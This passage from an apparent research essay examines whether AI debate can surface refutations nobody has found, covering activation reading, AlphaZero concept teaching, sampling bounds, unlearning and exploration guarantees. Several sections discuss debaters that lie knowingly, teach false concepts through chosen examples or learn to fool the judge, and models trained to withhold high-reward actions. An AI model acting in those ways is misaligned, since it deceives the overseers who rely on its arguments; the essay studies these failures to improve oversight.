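Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people who had read the notes would give to yᵢ, the actual outcome of case xᵢ. People then use the winning notes to judge new cases whose outcomes nobody knows.

Suppose there are two candidate notes about the alloy. The first says that samples with large crystal grains crack. People think this has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, and when they use it, they give the actual outcomes a probability of 90% on average. The second says that samples with odd serial numbers crack. People give this a chance of one in a million, but it fits the data better, at 95%. Treating those percentages as the same for every sample, and using natural logarithms, the scores are:

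| Note | Score with 20 samples | Score with 200 samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large grains crack | −6.7 | −25.7 |
| Odd serial numbers crack | −14.8 | −24.1 |

With 20 samples, people reject a rule based on serial numbers because it seems implausible. With 171 or more, the data outweigh that judgment. This is useful when a strange pattern is real, because a new concept may seem implausible at first. But if the laboratory happened to cast the odd-numbered samples in a faulty mould, people would learn a rule that fails everywhere else.

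The method could give a debate judge the background needed to settle claims that the judge otherwise couldn't. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, discussed how the method could strengthen debate. In principle, it could uncover new concepts and patterns that nobody has described, as long as someone has collected the data.

Imitative generalisation faces serious difficulties. People are bad at estimating how likely even simple statements are, and notes on a whole field could contain thousands of claims that affect one another. A language model searching for good notes would start with ones that resemble human writing, so a note that describes a truly new concept might be as improbable as the missing refutation itself. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano described the main ideas at a very high level and left many details to work out.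 The method remains a research proposal, with little evidence about how well it would work.

### Reading the opponent's activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the activations from its opponent's earlier turns. Training would treat these numbers as fixed, so a debater wouldn't learn to change its own activations to influence its opponent.

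They expect this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Suppose Alice has noticed a bug in a program but says the program is safe. If Bob can locate the bug by reading her activations, he can trigger it and win, but if he can tell only that she doesn't believe her claim, he still has nothing to show the judge.

Even that might help Bob search, just as knowing that the Jacobian conjecture was false helped ChatGPT refute the Gaussian Moments Conjecture. But if Alice believes a false claim, her activations may contain no sign of the problem. In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, she knows that one of her two statements is false but can't tell which one, so Bob can't learn which one from her.

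Bob would also have to be good at reading activations. Researchers have trained language models called activation oracles to answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an August experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who tested oracles on models they had trained to behave unusually. The oracles did much worse when there was no safe base model to build them from. This is a concern for debate because Bob is a copy of the model whose activations he reads. The experiment tested a worst case, in which the unusual behaviour was fully developed, so it remains unclear whether an oracle built from an early version of a model could still examine a later one.

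### Can people follow an argument built on a concept they lack?

A debater that finds a new refutation still has to get the judge to understand it, or at least check it. The closest experiment comes from chess, which AlphaZero learned, like Go, entirely through self-play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

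They began with AlphaZero's search, which compares the line of play it prefers with inferior ones. For each concept, they looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. In other words, the weighted sum of the activations is at least as high when AlphaZero plays its preferred moves. They favoured lists in which most of the weights are zero, to keep each concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

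They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests. A concept's example positions had to help another AI system learn to play similar positions, and the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on the edge of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen so that White can regroup on the other side. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

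Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. They tried to solve positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

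The result shows that people can probably learn some ideas that a machine discovered without them. It is less clear that a debate judge could do the same. The players were among the best in the world at a game people have studied for centuries, whereas no judge would have comparable skill in a field that no human has mastered. The researchers had also selected concepts that could be taught to another AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn.

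The new concepts may also have been fairly close to human ones. Schut and colleagues found that they often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier found many human concepts in the network, even though it had never seen a human game. A system working in a less familiar field might share fewer concepts with its judge.

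The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than arguments. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. A debater might therefore do better to show the judge several worked cases than to define the concept, although this would take more space than most debate formats allow.

Learning from examples is safe in chess because players can test a new plan by playing it out. A dishonest debater could choose examples that teach a false concept, and a judge with no similar test might learn it as readily as a true one.

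## How could anyone tell that a refutation is still missing?

Nobody can yet tell for an open question. When Bob fails to refute Alice's claim, the claim may be true, or it may be false with Bob never having tried the argument that defeats it. Researchers can limit how likely a given model is to make such an argument, and they can test debaters on claims whose refutations they already know.

### What Bob's failure is worth

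Bob's failure supports Alice's claim only to the extent that he would have succeeded if it were false. Suppose half the claims in some field are true, and Bob refutes a share f of the false ones and none of the true ones. Among the claims he leaves standing, the share that are true is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − f)) = 1 ÷ (2 − f).

If f is 90%, about 91% of the surviving claims are true. If f is 6%, the chance calculated earlier of making a one-in-a-million refutation in 64,000 tries, only 51.5% are true, and the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The transcripts could look the same in both cases.

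Stable training rewards don't show whether a refutation is still missing either, because they level off both when the debaters have run out of good arguments and when they have stopped sampling them.

More training may not help. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and developers retrain the model on those. If the accepted answers keep a scoring advantage, an undiscovered alternative can become rarer every round. Suppose Bob makes 1,000 critiques per round, and a refutation starts at one in a million and loses a tenth of its probability each round. The expected number of times he ever makes it is

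0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01.

So the chance that he never makes it is at least 99%, however long training lasts. Tying the model to a fixed base distribution keeps each probability within a fixed factor of its base value. But that factor can be enormous when the reward is strong and the tie is weak, and the tie can't help with an argument whose probability was already negligible in the base model.

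### What 10,000 failures rule out

If each critique has probability p of containing a correct refutation, the chance that n independent critiques all lack one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n failures we can say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/n.

After 10,000 failed critiques, the upper bound on the probability that a critique contains the refutation is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. If the true probability were one in a million, all 10,000 critiques would miss the refutation 99% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million critiques without a success. Arcadia Alignment paid about $500 for the 52,500 model calls it made per question in its debate experiments, so three million calls would cost about $29,000 at the same price. A developer could afford that for a few important claims but not for every claim in a training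 run.

The bound also applies only to one model answering one prompt. More samples from that model measure the same p more precisely, but they share the model's gaps and don't show what another model, or the same model with a search program, would find.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every correct refutation. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms are a bigger problem. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad critique in 1,000 would accept about 3,000 bad critiques out of the three million, alongside perhaps three correct ones. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, because the checker has to become more accurate as the remaining discoveries become rarer. Lean can meet that standard for formal proofs, but a judge reading ordinary prose probably can't.

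### Estimating what has not appeared

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't seen. One solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of observations whose species was seen exactly once. If 500 of 10,000 critiques contain a point found in no other critique, the next critique has about a 5% chance of containing a new point.

This estimate is too coarse for rare refutations. The error bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts an estimate from 10,000 samples within about five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing accuracy to one in a million would take about 26 trillion samples. A new point may also be nonsense, and Avestimehr and colleagues warn that the estimate measures variety within a batch, not how many valid discoveries remain.

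In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues kept nonsense out of their count by checking answers first. They repeatedly asked models to list mathematical theorems, kept those they could find in reference works, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and they estimated its total at 1,189. But their formula is a weighted sum of the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on. If Bob has never made a correct refutation, all those numbers are zero, so the estimate of how many he has left to find is also zero.

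Other methods steer the search towards a rare output. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to pick out partial answers that seem likely to lead to the target, and repeatedly shift sampling towards them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an earlier method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate harmful outputs with probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also notes that some of these methods need examples of the target, which can be just as hard to obtain. Nobody can supply an example of an unknown refutation, or even describe it, so these methods are more useful in experiments where the researchers know the refutation and the debaters don't.

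### Claims refuted after the training text ends

An experiment could use a model whose training text ends before anyone published the refutation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether models like this can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

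Current models trained on pre-1931 text are probably too weak for that. When the researchers showed them some examples of Python code, the models' only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. One model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues explain that modern documents may be labelled with dates that are too early, that old ones may contain modern introductions or footnotes, and that modern transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model meant to be trained only on text written before 1424. Its developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents.

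A common check is whether the model predicts later events less well than earlier ones. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), text from after talkie's cut-off took 41% more bits per byte to encode than text from before it. Talkie passes this check despite its known leaks, so passing doesn't show that a model has no leaks.

Disguising a historical case doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on five scientific disputes, two of them invented. The model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the researchers named the theories, but only 48% of the time when they changed all the names. Guessing would score 50%. Even with the names changed, the model always got the case of Einstein's relativity right, because the algebra made it recognizable.

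Testing models on recent mathematics avoids the need to train one only on older text. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a monthly test that asks models to prove false statements. Since August 2026, it has used only earlier claims that a newly published paper refutes. The models can run programs but can't search the internet. GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement in the August set, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, sometimes did. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is encouraging evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show that the model found the refutations, because a model can also avoid a false proof by admitting that it is stuck.

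Researchers could use claims like these in a debate experiment, choosing ones whose refutations a program or Lean can check. Alice would defend each claim and Bob would attack it. One pair of debaters would learn from a weaker model's verdicts. In a second pair, Bob would earn a reward only when the checker accepted his refutation. After equal training, both Bobs and the untrained model would each write 10,000 critiques of every claim in a separate test set, and the checker would count the correct refutations. The test set should include true claims, to show whether either Bob had learned to object to everything.

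If the Bob with the grounded reward found many more refutations than the other Bob, the judge's verdict would probably be the obstacle. If neither Bob found any, the cause could be a low prior or a lack of ability. The experiment would also give an estimate of f, but it would probably be too high for open questions, because the test contains only refutations that somebody eventually found.

Dates are still an imperfect safeguard, since an idea may circulate before its publication. Where developers publish the training text, searching it would catch some leaks. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), tests on unsolved problems are stronger evidence if researchers record the question, the system and any human help before anyone knows the answer. In debate, researchers could record verdicts on open conjectures now and wait to see which conjectures are disproved. The wait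 might be short, since mathematicians and AI systems settled so many problems in 2026.

### Removing a known refutation

Researchers could remove a known refutation from what a model has learned and test whether the model can find it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) reports no experiments but proposes removing a result along with its paraphrases, supporting steps and any chain of facts that leads to it. The model would then try to derive the result again, and a proof checker or a set of program tests would show whether it had succeeded.

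Yang's examples include the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a phrase in a text. The obvious method can take nearly a billion comparisons to find a 1,000-letter phrase in a million-letter text, while this algorithm needs about two million at most. In a debate version, Alice would claim that no method can guarantee fewer than 100 million comparisons, and Bob could refute her by inventing one that does. A grounded reward would be based on the number of comparisons his program makes on difficult texts, and a verdict reward on the decision of a judge who only reads his explanation.

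A second model trained on the complete text should also take part. If the second model makes the refutation and the judge rejects it, the judge is at fault. Because the researchers know what they removed, they could use rare-event methods to measure whether training made Bob more likely to make the refutation, even if Bob never made it in an ordinary debate.

Removal is difficult to do well. The researchers would also have to remove related fast algorithms, because those would refute Alice's claim too. Yang notes that unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to make it forget, may only suppress knowledge, and that a little further training can bring it back. Debate training is further training, so it could bring back suppressed knowledge that researchers might mistake for a discovery.

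Filtering the text and training a new model from scratch would be safer but much more expensive. It can also fail. In the earlier experiment, new models completed passages even though researchers had deleted the exact copies from the training text. Removing too much also spoils the test. In mathematics, every theorem follows from the axioms, so someone has to decide how many of the steps leading to a theorem to leave in the text.

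### Planting flaws in false arguments

Researchers can also write the false argument themselves. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into scientific papers and other models tried to locate them. The best model found 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses. GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the difficulty depends partly on which model inserts the error. Some of the inserted "errors" may not be errors. Planted errors may also leave traces in the writing, which a critic could learn to spot without understanding the argument.

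Using real flaws avoids that problem. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of errors in proofs from papers that their authors had withdrawn from a conference. Of the 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, 12 received a rating of at least 5 out of 10, as did 2 of the 13 that reviewers had called correct. The samples are small, and human reviewers had already noticed these flaws, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the model would detect flaws that people would miss.

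Researchers might have to invent a subject to test whether debaters can find a new kind of flaw. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws as a test of scientific discovery. In a very simple version for debate, researchers could define an operation a ★ b = 2a + b. Alice then gives a long proof that treats (a ★ b) ★ c and a ★ (b ★ c) as equal. With every number set to 1, the first is 7 and the second is 5, so the step fails. A program could reward Bob, her opponent, for naming a step and an example that breaks it. In another version, a judge would read his objection and decide whether it succeeds.

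Nobody has written about this operation, but mathematicians have long known that regrouping isn't always allowed. An invented world therefore makes it easier to give Bob a new case than a new kind of objection. To make the kind of objection new to him too, researchers would have to remove every similar objection from his training text, which would be difficult.

### Checking for strategies left untried

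None of these tests shows whether a particular debater has missed something on an open question. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees" for this, meaning evidence that the debaters haven't left high-reward strategies untried. They wrote in 2025 that no robust method was known and called this a "major gap" in their safety case. They were mainly concerned with models that hold back on purpose, so their ideas may work less well for an argument the model fails to find.

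The simplest approach is to sample many answers from a trusted model and measure how much the best answer's reward improves with the number of samples. This gives a lower bound on what more exploration could achieve. Finding a better argument among the samples would prove that the debaters had missed something, but finding none gives only the 3/n bound. Arcadia Alignment came close to this approach in a study, and regards its failure to find an overall benefit from stronger critics as inconclusive, partly because its estimates became noisier as it selected more strongly.

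A large improvement can also be misleading with a verdict reward. In the earlier example, Bob won with 14% of his replies, although almost none of them identified the real flaw. The best of 64 such replies would nearly always win, but rarely because it identified that flaw. Buhl and colleagues say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward.

Another test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward falls, self-play had left a winning strategy unused, as it did when a new attacker beat KataGo. I think this is the most promising practical test for arguments that Bob can build in rewarded steps, or that self-play had made rarer. When he must find a refutation all at once, extra training does little, and starting him from a different model or giving him a search program could help much more. Someone must also inspect his winning critiques,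 because Alice's reward would fall too if he had learned to fool the judge.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the benefits of further exploration. Such a model might learn that claims of a certain type are often refuted after a longer search, and its predictions could alert developers without the refutation itself being found. This is therefore one of the few ideas that could work for an argument the debater almost never samples. But the model would have to be trained on past claims whose refutations people eventually found, and there are few of those in a field that no human has mastered.

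In its research agenda, UK AISI strongly expects that developers will need new ways to examine a model's internal workings. One suggestion is to look for signs in the model's weights that some additional training data would greatly increase its reward. In principle, this could reveal an argument just beyond what the model currently produces, but UK AISI doubts whether existing interpretability methods will scale to advanced models.

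Researchers have made more progress since 2025 on detecting models that deliberately hold back. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid actions that would earn high rewards. They could detect these simple cases by monitoring the models' reasoning and actions or by adding noise to their weights. But their definition of exploration hacking requires the model to already have the ability it hides. If a debater has never had the idea behind a refutation, monitoring its reasoning would reveal no plan to conceal it, and adding noise to its weights would uncover no suppressed skill.
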